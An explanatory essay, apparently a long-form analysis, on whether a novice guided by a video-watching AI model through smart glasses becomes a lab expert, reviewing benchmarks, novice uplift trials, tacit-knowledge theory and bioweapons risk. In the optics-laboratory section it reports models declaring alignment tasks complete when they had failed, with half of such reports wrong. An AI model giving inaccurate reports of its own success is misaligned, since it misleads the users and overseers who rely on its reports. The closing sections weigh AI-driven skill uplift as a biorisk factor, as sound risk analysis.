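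As the wearer works, the glasses stream video to a server in the building or in the cloud. The server receives it in segments of roughly five to ten seconds and passes each one to the model at four frames a second, so the model gets 20 to 40 still pictures at a time. The model compares them with the protocol and sends back a short structured message, which an app on the glasses turns into text or sound.

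Suppose the student is wearing these glasses and is about to fill her third tube from the first. Her mistake becomes visible when she dips the pipette into the wrong tube, and she can't undo it once she releases the dye into the third, say eight seconds later. The model gets nothing until the current segment ends. Cong and colleagues call the feedback real-time but don't give the delay, so assume one second for the analysis and two more for a voice to say "draw from the second tube instead." The segment must then end within five seconds of the mistake becoming visible. The warning always arrives in time with five-second segments, though sometimes only just, and about half the time with ten-second segments.

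Her hands can move much faster than that. Reaching for a tube takes about a second, so the model receives four frames of it, and pressing the plunger may take half as long. If her thumb slips and the plunger springs back, this may happen entirely between two frames.

### Stopping an error or reporting it

How long an error stays reversible matters most. If the student forgets to mix the second tube, she can still mix it any time before she draws from it. If she should let a tube stand for five minutes, the model has five minutes to stop her from moving on. But if she splashes dye into a neighbouring tube, that tube is contaminated before the segment ends, and the model can only report it.

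Cong and colleagues say LabOS could flag both wrong incubation times and lapses in sterile technique. A warning about incubation time can arrive in time for the wearer to act, but one about sterility may well arrive after the contamination. Scientific American describes the system as stepping in before the wearer can make the mistake, which is plausible for slow errors but not for fast ones.

Late reports are still useful. The student can throw away a spoiled third tube and make another in a minute. In a procedure that takes a week, a report on the first day could keep the student from wasting the other six.

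To stop an error, a model often has to recognise it before it is complete. *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of first-person recordings of industrial work, tests this by giving the model only the first half of the frames in a segment and having it predict whether the action is a mistake. This is harder than judging a finished action, because a hand moving towards the wrong tube looks much like a hand moving past it.

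Developers can also shorten the delay. In *Pro²Assist*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built glasses that guide people through household tasks such as making tea or a sandwich. The system uses the movement of the wearer's head and hands to choose when to consult the model, instead of waiting for a fixed segment to end. People tend to keep their heads still while they concentrate on handling something and move them when they look for the next object. With a fairly small model, the system kept each inference within half a second.

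Xu and colleagues also score timeliness, which most accuracy tests don't measure. A prompt for the right step scores 1 at the start of the period when it would be useful, and the score falls to 0.37 by the end. A later prompt, or one for the wrong step, scores 0.

Their system mainly gives instructions for the next step, which is a sensible use of a slow connection. If the instruction to draw from the second tube reaches the student before she starts to move, the eight-second delay matters less and she probably never needs the warning.

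Catching mistakes as they happen is harder. In *RegulAR*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a headset that checked for errors every five seconds while 12 people made scrambled eggs or scented candles. Six noticed a delay, and some warnings came too late. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) argue in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, that accurate components don't make a useful system if the feedback arrives when the wearer can't use it.

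### How well models find errors

The model also has to find the error. To test whether models can do this, Cong and colleagues assembled LabSuperVision, a set of more than 200 video sessions, most of them two to ten minutes long, which seven researchers recorded during real laboratory work. Five experts marked where each step began and ended, and labelled the errors.

The researchers gave four general models a video and one of two tasks. In the first, the model had to write out the procedure, which graders compared with the correct protocol. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 out of 5. In the second, the model had to find the errors, and the leading models scored only about 2. A score of 2 meant that a model had found few of the real errors or had reported several that weren't there. The models had the whole recording, so these scores don't reflect the difficulty of warning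 somebody in time.

Cong and colleagues then trained a model on laboratory videos and reported that its largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy. That would be a big improvement, but they were evaluating their own system, on material set aside from the same collections that supplied its training videos. Accuracy also usually includes correct steps the model leaves unflagged, as well as errors it catches. If one segment in ten contained an error, a model that never gave a warning would be 90% accurate. To predict what happens at the student's bench, an assessor needs to know what share of errors the model catches and how often it flags a correct step.

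The general models in that comparison date from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. But a novice needs a model to do more than spot deviations. *LabOPBench* (2026) tests laboratory judgement with 756 questions that experts wrote from real laboratory materials in organic synthesis and materials science. A model has to judge what the evidence supports, including whether somebody should make a further check before acting. It also has to consider the particular experiment, because a laboratory observation means little on its own. If the student's third tube looks pale, for example, the model can't call that a mistake without information about how pale the tube should be.

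Models may also detect that something has gone wrong without identifying when. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests them on recordings of robots in chemistry laboratories. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model, detected failures with 59.5% accuracy but located them in time with 5.6% accuracy. Three other small models did a little better at locating failures, at 12% to 14%, but worse at detecting them. Robots fail differently from people, and larger models would probably do better. But the gap matters for a novice, who may need to know when the error happened to work out which tube to throw away.

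### When the model has the controls

Current models do much better in an optics laboratory where nothing happens until they act. Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, let general models align laser beams by looking at camera images and turning motorised mirrors. After each move, the model received a new image and chose the next move, with no novice involved.

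In one task with two mirrors, the model had to place a faint beam on top of a bright one. This made the faint beam hard to see, but it also disappeared if it left the camera's view, so a picture with only one visible beam could mean success or failure. In one successful run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked by moving the mirror a little to each side and confirming that the faint beam reappeared on opposite sides of the bright one. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in nine of ten runs, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B in none.

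The student's last tube poses a similar problem, because it is so pale that a camera may not be able to tell it from a tube of plain water. The model can check its record of what she has done, or it can ask her to hold the tube against a white card beside a tube of water. Asking for a better view is itself a skill, and the optics models showed it clearly in a task with four mirrors. At first no light reached the final camera position. The models had a robotic arm move the camera back to where they could see the beam, then aligned the mirrors one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all ten.

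These are good results, but the set-up removed much of what makes the student's bench difficult. A laser beam stays more or less in place while the model generates its answer, but a student's hand keeps moving. A novice told to "press a little more gently" also has to decide how gently, whereas a motor turns by roughly the number of steps the model specifies. The researchers also wrote useful strategies into the models' instructions, including how to check a possible alignment, and an assessor should count that advice as human expertise inside the system.

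The models' reports of success were also unreliable. In the two-mirror task, all three models reported the job complete in every run, and 15 of those 30 reports were wrong. A novice who has learned what success looks like only from the model has little reason to doubt such a report, whereas an experienced physicist could look at the beam and disagree.

### What watching and telling can pass on

Even a fast and accurate model could pass on only some of what an expert knows. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins studied a case in which knowledge failed to pass between laboratories. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating, which mattered for designing gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories in the West took about 20 years to repeat the result. Collins followed the work at Glasgow University, where Moscow physicists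 came to help. One of them greased the thread that held the crystal by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

A camera would have recorded that gesture, but a model without the information that grease mattered might have labelled it as scratching. Collins divided the knowledge that fails to pass between laboratories into five kinds, and the student's glasses handle some of them much better than others.

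*Concealed* knowledge consists of tricks that people keep to themselves or that journals have no room to print. The model has no competitive reason to withhold a trick, but it can pass one on only if someone has recorded it. Cong and colleagues had an experienced researcher wear the glasses during one procedure so that LabOS could use the recording to coach a novice. Such a recording might capture tricks that the written protocol leaves out.

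*Mismatched salience* means that two people attend to different features of the same experiment, so the expert leaves out something the newcomer needs to know. Collins thought they could solve this by watching each other work. The glasses let the model see the student work, but she can't watch it make a dilution.

The half they do provide is valuable. Before building their headset, Ye and colleagues gave six people an assistant that answered only when spoken to. The participants often paused to ask whether they had done a step properly and could move on, rather than to hear what came next. A novice can ask "Is this right?" without knowing which details matter.

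*Ostensive* knowledge is what people convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel something for themselves. Glasses can point by highlighting the right tube and demonstrate by playing a recording of an expert. Researchers are also testing whether models can generate demonstrations, for example with *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark for generated videos of laboratory procedures. None of these methods lets the student feel how hard an expert presses the plunger.

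*Unrecognized* knowledge is something an expert does without realising that it matters, like the technician whose late timer gave her better results. Visitors can pick up such habits without either side noticing. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* describes software designed to capture them by generating protocols from researchers' videos. It could identify common mistakes in a protein-analysis laboratory, but its recognition of spatial detail still needed work. A model can put a habit into an instruction once the software has found it. But the student has no expert beside her to imitate, so she misses any habit that nobody has yet found.

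Collins called the last kind *uncognized* or *uncognizable*. He compared it to speaking grammatically, which people do without knowing how and learn by imitation over a long apprenticeship. If parts of experimental work are like this, the model can encourage the student to keep practising, but it can't give her the ability in a message. A laboratory can sometimes avoid the problem. LabOS, for example, can hand some repetitive steps to a robotic arm, so the student doesn't have to learn them.

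### Twenty steps

Individual corrections matter because small errors accumulate. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and a novice working alone has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Now suppose the model catches a share *c* of her mistakes early enough for her to correct them. The chance of a mistake that survives falls to 0.1 × (1 − *c*) per step, so the chance of a clean run is:

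(1 − 0.1 × (1 − *c*))²⁰

If the pair catches and corrects 80% of mistakes (*c* = 80%), 2% of steps still go wrong, and 67% of runs finish without an uncorrected mistake. If *c* is 40%, only 29% of runs do. For 90% of runs to do so, *c* would have to be about 95%.

An 80% detection rate is plausible, at least in a kitchen. The log analysis that Ye and colleagues published implies that their headset recognised 88 of 109 errors, or 81%. It also raised 26 false alarms. They ran the same model without their system's task map, which recorded the order that steps had to follow. That version recognised 52 of 72 errors and raised 81 false alarms. With such a map, software can infer from the student filling the third tube that she has skipped the second. Much of what looks like skilled observation may therefore be good record-keeping, as it was with the speed bugs in Hutchins's cockpit.

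After recognising an error, the model still has to warn the student in time to correct it. If the model catches 80% of the student's mistakes but half of its warnings come too late, the student gets a timely warning for only 40% of mistakes, and the share of clean runs drops from 67% to 29%.

False alarms can do as much damage. In the version without the map, one participant kept receiving suggestions to add milk that was already in the eggs, and ended up with a mixture that was too thin. Suppose the student's model wrongly objects to 5% of her correct steps, and that obeying it spoils half of those. This adds a little over two spoiled steps per hundred:

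| What the model does | Steps that still go wrong | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 12% |
| Catches 40% of mistakes in time | 6% | 29% |
| Catches 80% in time | 2% | 67% |
| Catches 95% in time | 0.5% | 90% |
| Catches 80% in time, with false alarms | 4.25% | 42% |
| Catches 80%, half of them too late, with false alarms | 8.25% | 18% |

The figures for the model's behaviour are invented, but they show how a model can easily have a promising detection rate and still help very little. In the last row, the student does only slightly better than she would alone. An expert needs the model less but could benefit more from it, because she would ignore many of the false alarms.

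The calculation also assumes that every step is equally risky for every novice, which is unlikely. Suppose half of the novices never make a mistake and the other half make one in 20% of their steps. The average is still 10%, but 51% of runs are clean without any model, because the careful half always succeed. A model that catches 80% of mistakes raises this to 72%, a gain of 21 percentage points compared with 55 in the original calculation. An assessor who knew only the average error rate would greatly overestimate the uplift.

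One mistake can also cause others. If the student's second tube is too strong, every later tube will be too, however carefully she makes it. The model's mistakes can spread in the same way. In the one four-mirror run that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it misidentified a diffuse red glow as the beam at the first camera position. The error carried through the rest of the run, which ended with the model reporting success when the camera showed another red blur.

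The errors that a model misses are likely to cluster in particular steps. Suppose it catches every mistake in 16 of the steps and none in the other four, because her hand always hides the tube. It still catches 80% of mistakes overall, and 66% of runs are clean, almost the same as before. But all the failures now come from the same four steps. A second camera on the other side of the rack, or a colleague who looks at those four tubes, could prevent nearly all of them, while having the model check the same video again wouldn't help.

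## What trials of novices with AI models have found

In the largest trial of novices at a laboratory bench, each of 153 people first had to make 15 dilutions of a yellow food dye, all within 5% of the right strength. So few managed it that on the second day the organisers let people move on to harder tasks if they came within 10%.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and offered 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques.

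These novices had less help than the student. They received safety training but no equipment training or written procedure. For each task they got only a goal, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Four more tasks followed the dye task: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, using cells to make a harmless biological product, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The first three formed the core sequence, which was the trial's main test. Together the tasks resemble a workflow that somebody could misuse, so the researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

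### Why 5.2% and 1.4 times can both be right

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine completions in total, the result is too uncertain to show whether the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

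Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The separate tasks give more information because more people completed them. The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant.

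After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. It accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses tasks with many successes to inform the estimates for tasks with few. They estimate that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this analysis, the probability that models give no benefit is about one in seven.

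The two results are compatible. If models made people 1.4 times as likely to complete the core sequence, and 6.6% would complete it without them, the group with models would average about seven successes and the other group five. With numbers that small, the group with models would still have fewer successes about one time in five by chance. The combined analysis puts the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, rather than the 0.79 from the raw counts, because it also uses results from the tasks where models seemed to help.

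That borrowing also weakens the 1.4 estimate, because it assumes that a model's effect is broadly similar across tasks, and the DNA task gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers also chose the analysis after learning that their main test had too few successes to be informative. The estimate is a reasonable best guess, but it doesn't establish that models help.

Active Site's summary of the trial it ran, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as large, since at the top of the interval a success rate of 6.6% would rise to about 17%.

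### Getting further without finishing

Counting only completed tasks doesn't show how far people got. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the dye task into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models got through each step except the last one of the DNA task. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

In the DNA task, novices with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others. They were no better at asking for the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, and novices were unlikely to spot these mistakes.

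More than half of the group without models learned to keep cells alive with only the internet to help. People traditionally learn this from a mentor, partly because it involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues think the result challenges the assumption that such tacit knowledge makes the task hard. It also fits Collins and Thorne's view that users of an established technique write down more and more of what they know, though in this case they had also filmed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

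YouTube's popularity suggests that novices benefit from watching an expert do the work, whereas a seeing model watches the novice. The trial gives no reason to think that either kind of watching can replace the other. Glasses that played a recording of an expert at the right moment might be more useful than glasses that only issued corrections.

Between the second week and the last, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the participants with models weren't simply finding the work harder.

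### Photographs, not continuous video

Participants with models could show them pictures, and 60% uploaded at least one. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Anthropic's models. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to keep cells alive, and neither were people who used the models more overall.

This is weak evidence against the value of images. A novice whose cells are dying has more reason to send photographs than one whose cells are thriving, so the people who sent the most might do no better than average even if every photograph helped. An evaluator would have to assign cameras at random to measure the effect of images.

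The pair in this trial therefore falls between a novice with a text-only model and a novice with a seeing model. Sending photographs is very different from continuous video, because the novice must first suspect that something is worth photographing. The student who went back to her first tube suspected nothing, so only a model already receiving video could have caught her mistake.

The trial provides little evidence about how much continuous video would help. It does show that a novice with a strong model and a camera phone can fail at well-documented tasks over eight weeks. But those models date from mid-2025, and no published bench trial of novices appears to have used one released in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They suggest that better interfaces, including augmented reality, might help novices more.

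The standard of success was also lenient in some respects. Most tasks required only one good result, however many failures came before it. The cell task was stricter because participants had to keep the cells healthy through three successive rounds. The researchers did not plant a fault for participants to find, take the models away to test what participants had learned, or have experts attempt the same tasks for comparison.

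### Smaller bench studies

Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular peptide. Some had only the internet, and the others also had one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The results favoured the group with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant, which isn't surprising with ten people. If each group had five members, even four successes against one would not be significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 10% of the time.

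Few studies have tested novices working with AI models, because such studies are hard to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these uplift studies the gold standard, but notes that they take a lot of time and money.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a demanding biology procedure. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who used only the internet. How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. If 20% did, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the group with models succeeded, and if 60% did, it would mean 88%. Either way, the gain is large and clearly more than chance. But writing a feasible plan is not the same as completing the experiment, as Hong and colleagues'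 participants found.

AISI gives much less detail about laboratory work. It reports from internal studies that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and describes no comparison group. These omissions matter because more than half of the novices in Hong and colleagues' cell task succeeded with the internet alone.

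AISI's finding about heavier users may not conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues, even though usage didn't predict success there. The trial's estimate for usage was uncertain enough to allow for a fair-sized benefit, and persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, whatever the model contributes.

AISI also tested models on questions with photographs, written to imitate a novice who needs help with a bacterial culture or an instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and AISI first saw models beat the experts in mid-2025. This is good evidence that models can interpret photographs of a lab bench, but it does not test how well a novice and a model work together. The evaluators had already noticed the problem, which is often the hard part for a beginner, and had chosen what to photograph and what to ask.

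### LabOS's junior scientists

LabOS is the closest match to the seeing model in this claim, and its developers have published one result with junior scientists. The system recorded experienced scientists doing a cell-engineering procedure, then guided the juniors through it. Cong and colleagues report that the juniors achieved "over 80% efficiency".

Cong and colleagues base the 80% figure on the level of a protein in the treated cells, so it seems to describe the share of cells that the procedure changed. It doesn't mean that 80% of the scientists succeeded. Cong and colleagues don't state how many junior scientists took part, how many attempts the juniors made or what efficiency the experts reached.

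The paper also describes no group that did the same work without the glasses. The system's *Supplementary Methods and Notes* cover the training of the model, the test videos and the software, but add no trial of novices and no control group. Some of the junior scientists might have reached 80% with a good written procedure instead of the glasses. They may not have been novices either, since junior scientists in cell-biology laboratories have often used pipettes for years.

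Cong and colleagues also show examples in which correct work gave the expected result and incorrect work failed. These examples confirm that the mistakes matter. Showing that the warnings prevent failures would require comparing people who received warnings with people who didn't. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto researcher who was not involved in LabOS, told Scientific American that shared standards and validation will be critical for systems like it.

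The result makes it plausible that a laboratory can record a skilled person's work and use the recording to train others. As evidence that a model and a novice form one distributed expert, however, it is only a demonstration, and it is weaker than the Los Alamos pilot in one respect, because it lacked the control group that the pilot had.

### The same question without a bench

Novices with models do far better when the work takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with models to novices with only the internet. Scale AI, which published the study, describes ten tasks from eight sets of test problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as the others (interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts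 had attempted.

A novice with a model can perform at an expert's level on written problems. The difference between four times and 1.4 times cannot all be attributed to the novices' lack of manual skill, because the two studies used different tasks and measured success differently, and part of the trouble in Hong and colleagues' trial was bad advice about DNA. A fair test would give the same novices a written problem and then ask them to carry out their own answer.

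Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than the models could provide.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or waiting. Some participants used a language model, and the rest used whatever sources they liked. The models did better when the researchers gave them the cases directly than when participants consulted them, and participants who used a model did no better than the rest.

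Information can get lost in both directions in such a conversation. A user may leave out an important symptom, or may receive a correct suggestion and not act on it. At the bench, a camera should reduce the first kind of loss, because the novice no longer has to describe what is in front of her. It can help with the second only if the model detects that she has misunderstood an instruction, such as which tube to use, and tries again.

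Nobody can repeat Bean and colleagues' main comparison at a lab bench, because a model without hands can't make a dilution series alone. An evaluator could instead have an experienced technician follow the model's advice exactly. If the technician's dilutions are good and the novice's aren't, the advice was good enough and the novice and model went wrong in carrying it out. The technician would need strict instructions not to correct the model, and might find them hard to follow.

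### Combining people with AI

Psychologists and computer scientists had found similar losses before most people had used a language model. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. Margondai and colleagues describe this research as showing that simply pairing a person with an AI system often gives worse results than the better of the two would achieve alone.

That research is now mainly of historical interest for a seeing model, because most of the experiments predate today's language models and many used simple systems that sorted cases into categories. The results also varied widely. The meta-analysis attributes nearly 98% of the variation to real differences between the experiments rather than to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair. The comparison between the pair and its better member working alone is still useful. An evaluator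 who compares the pair only with an unaided novice will find a gain quite easily, and may never notice that the better member would do better alone.

One reason for a shortfall is over-reliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 319 people in office and professional jobs described 936 times they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. The survey relied on self-reports, and the link doesn't prove that confidence reduced critical thinking. People may be most confident in the AI on easy tasks, which need less thinking.

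Studies of pilots, which go back further, found that automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If laboratories follow the same pattern, a technician who works with a seeing model for years will still pipette well but will struggle when something unexpected happens.

The evidence from medicine is weaker than it first looked. The Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their centres had introduced it than before, involved only nineteen doctors. Margondai and colleagues point out that the patients differed between the two periods, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. By contrast, two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.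 This is only partly reassuring, because students using a calculator still choose which sum to do, whereas a seeing model may choose every step.

### Which standards have been tested

The table compares these results with the standards and probes that a full trial of the pair would need. It covers only laboratory bench work, so it omits the studies done on a computer.

| Standard or probe | Novice with a model that reads text or photographs | Novice with a model that watches continuously |
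|---|---|---|
| Completes a task once | Tested. Hong and colleagues found no gain on the core sequence and a probable modest gain on single tasks | Reported by Cong and colleagues for junior scientists, without a control group |
| Repeats it reliably | Tested in part, by three successive rounds in one task | Not tested |
| Matches experts | Not tested | Claimed for one procedure, without published figures for the experts |
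| Finds and fixes a planted fault | Not tested. AISI tested models alone, on written questions | Not tested |
| Adapts to changed materials | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Novice works on without the model | Not tested | Unclear, because the juniors' result may reflect training, live guidance or both |
| A new novice takes over | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adds something the field accepts | Not tested | Not tested with novices |

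## Who holds the competence, and what follows for risk assessment

Suppose the student and the model pass the tests, which nobody has yet run. They make their dilution series, notice the blue water and start again with clean water. The next morning, the laboratory's subscription to the model has lapsed. The food chemist asks the student for another six tubes and an explanation of why each is a tenth as strong as the last.

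How the student copes is evidence about who made the first series succeed. It might have been the student, the model, the two together, or the community whose recorded practice the model was trained on.

### Credit for what a tool makes possible

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about knowledge. According to the credit theory, a person knows something only if she deserves credit for getting it right, which means her own abilities must be the main reason she did. The theory explains why a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The guesser doesn't deserve credit for being right, just as an archer doesn't deserve credit when the wind corrects a bad shot and it hits the target.

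Vaesen (2010), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, argues that ordinary tools refute the theory. He starts from a case by Duncan Pritchard, in which a man reads a broken thermometer and a friendly demon keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. The man's beliefs about the temperature are always correct, but they aren't knowledge, because the demon makes them correct. Vaesen points out that if the demon leaves and the thermometer works, the man still relies on somebody else, the manufacturer.

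A credit theorist can reply that the man chose the thermometer and learned to trust it. Vaesen therefore describes Sissi, who inspects X-ray images of luggage and did not choose her scanner. Inspectors like her lose concentration, and their performance drops by almost half within half an hour. Newer scanners keep them alert by occasionally adding a false image of a forbidden object. Sissi's employer has installed one, and she spots a real bomb that she would have missed on the old machine. Vaesen concludes that she knows the bomb is there but deserves little credit for being right, since her abilities were the same with either scanner. He gives most of the credit to her supervisor, who helped design the new scanner.

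One objection is that people can share credit. Vaesen answers that if Sissi's abilities need only be one cause among many, the theory no longer excludes lucky guesses, because a lucky guesser's abilities also play some part. An opponent could instead treat the scanner as part of Sissi's mind, so that her enlarged abilities explain the success. Vaesen accepts that this view would save the theory, but leaves others to defend the view. Kelp (2011) argues that Pritchard's and Vaesen's cases pose no new problem, because existing versions of the theory can deal with them.

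For an assessor, the most useful point in Sissi's case is that who gets the credit depends on the comparison. Vaesen keeps the inspector the same and changes the scanner, so the scanner accounts for the difference. If he had kept the scanner and compared an attentive inspector with a careless one, the inspector would have accounted for it. Similarly, the model gets the credit when an evaluator compares one student with and without it, and the student gets the credit when the evaluator compares steady and clumsy students who use the same model. Both comparisons are valid, but a laboratory without a subscription is mainly interested in what the student can do without the model.

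### After the subscription lapses

If the student can't make the tubes again without the model, that suggests the success wasn't hers, but she may have lost equipment rather than skill. A microscopist without a microscope can't examine a slide, but she can still explain what she would look for. The chemist's question is therefore useful in addition to the request for more tubes. If the student loses count but can explain why filling the third tube from the first spoils the series, she understood the work and relied on the model to keep her place. If she can neither repeat the series nor explain it, little of the competence was hers.

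The Roman philosopher Seneca told of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man with a bad memory who bought slaves who had each learned a poet by heart. They fed him lines at dinner, and he claimed to know whatever anyone in his household knew. Wheeler notes in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* that credit theorists usually assume the relevant abilities are inside the knower's head. Without that assumption, it is harder to explain what was wrong with Sabinus's claim. The best explanation may be that he would have lost access to Homer's lines when the slave who had memorized them left, just as the student loses the dye series without the AI model.

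According to a review of the collection *Extended Epistemology*, Pritchard's later view is that a person can have extended knowledge if she has integrated the device into her cognitive character. A technician who has worn the glasses for a year and knows which warnings to doubt might qualify. Her success would then be her own while she has the glasses, but she still couldn't repeat it without them.

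The case for crediting the model is that it keeps its competence after the lapse. A beginner in another laboratory can put on the glasses that afternoon and make six good tubes, and the model could answer the chemist's question. But the model still can't make the tubes by itself. If Vaesen's treatment of Sissi is right, the credit may pass to the model's designer, because he credits the scanner's designer instead of the scanner.

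The claim that the success belonged to the pair is the hardest to test this way, because the pair no longer exists after the lapse, which doesn't show that it never did. Two trapeze artists who separate can no longer perform their catch, though they could before. But each of them would probably need months of practice with a new partner, whereas a newcomer might replace the student on the first day.

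*Evaluating distributed cognition* (2014) adapts the credit theory to cases like science, where many people share the processing of information, so credit need not go to just one person. Giere would still say that only the student came to know anything. The review of *Extended Epistemology* describes a contributor, a longtime sceptic about extended minds, who accepts a case of joint knowledge because the parties share an intention and keep track of it together. The student clearly intended to make a dye series, but it is much less clear whether the model intended anything, so even this concession may not cover the pair.

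Collins's work on collective tacit knowledge fits best with crediting the community with the competence. On this view, the student has lost only one route to what the community knows. A technician down the corridor can still show her how to make the series and explain it to the chemist. But a printed recipe, a good pair and a bad pair all draw on the same community, so this view doesn't help an assessor decide which pair to trust.

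For the dye series, the community probably deserves most of the credit for the method, and the model for applying it to this student's mistakes. The competence she has the next morning is her own. Assigning credit doesn't settle how dangerous a model is, because a person who wants a single result may not care who deserves the credit.

### Whether lack of skill is the barrier

People who assess the risk of biological weapons have long taken some comfort from the idea that making one requires tacit knowledge as well as the scientific literature. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 paper for RAND, a US research organisation, that safety assessments relied too heavily on this assumption. They pointed to people without formal training who had built other kinds of complex weapons. They also argued that people can put into words what makes biological work succeed, and that language models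 could already do so. In their view, common tests of models also overlooked the help that skilled people get from the models.

Two older books instead locate the barrier in social and organisational conditions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that money, materials and trained scientists had not been enough. The programmes also needed teams that stayed together, managers who let people share what they learned, and years of practice. Secrecy made all of these harder. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticised analysts who concentrated on materials and techniques and neglected the social conditions that make techniques work.

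A defender of the older view can reply to Brent and McKelvey that accurate instructions are not the same as a successful experiment. Few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial finished the core sequence, even with instructions from models. Famous cases of untrained people who succeeded also leave out those who tried and gave up.

Brent and McKelvey's side can answer that a determined person may have more time and better models than the trial allowed. They can add that state programmes had ambitious aims and somebody with smaller aims may need less organisation. A model might even do some of a team's work, such as keeping records that survive when a member leaves. Defenders of the older view can respond that a model records only what people tell or show it, and that it doesn't make colleagues trust each other or stop a manager from hiding failures.

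AI researchers have had a version of this dispute. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, includes questions about finding faults in laboratory work and counts this as a kind of tacit knowledge. But if a written question can capture that knowledge, it is tacit only in Collins's relational sense. *The WMDP Benchmark* also responds to the objection that obstacles other than knowledge matter more. It argues that automation and outsourcing may lower those obstacles, that knowledge can help people overcome them, and that more knowledge increases the expected harm even if they remain.

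By contrast, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available gave users little beyond what the internet already offered. That conclusion is now out of date. A month later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that models lower some barriers for both novices and experts. The 2024 paper also identified a more lasting gap in the theory. It observed that access to information is only one part of a chain that leads to harm, and that nobody had worked out in detail how better information changes the risk across the whole chain.

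The fact that other barriers remain isn't enough to dismiss the risk from a model that supplies skill. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups attempt a long technical project that needs both skill and good organisation. A tenth of them have the skill and 4% have the organisation. If the two are independent, four groups have both. A model that raises the share with the skill to half would increase that number fivefold, to 20, even if it did nothing to improve any group's organisation.

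But if skill comes from working in a well-organised team, as Ouagrham-Gormley's account suggests, all 40 well-organised groups may already be among the 100 skilled ones. The number of groups with both skill and good organisation would then be 40 before and after the model arrives. The dispute therefore depends on whether some people have everything a project needs except the skill.

### What "the pair is an expert" would add

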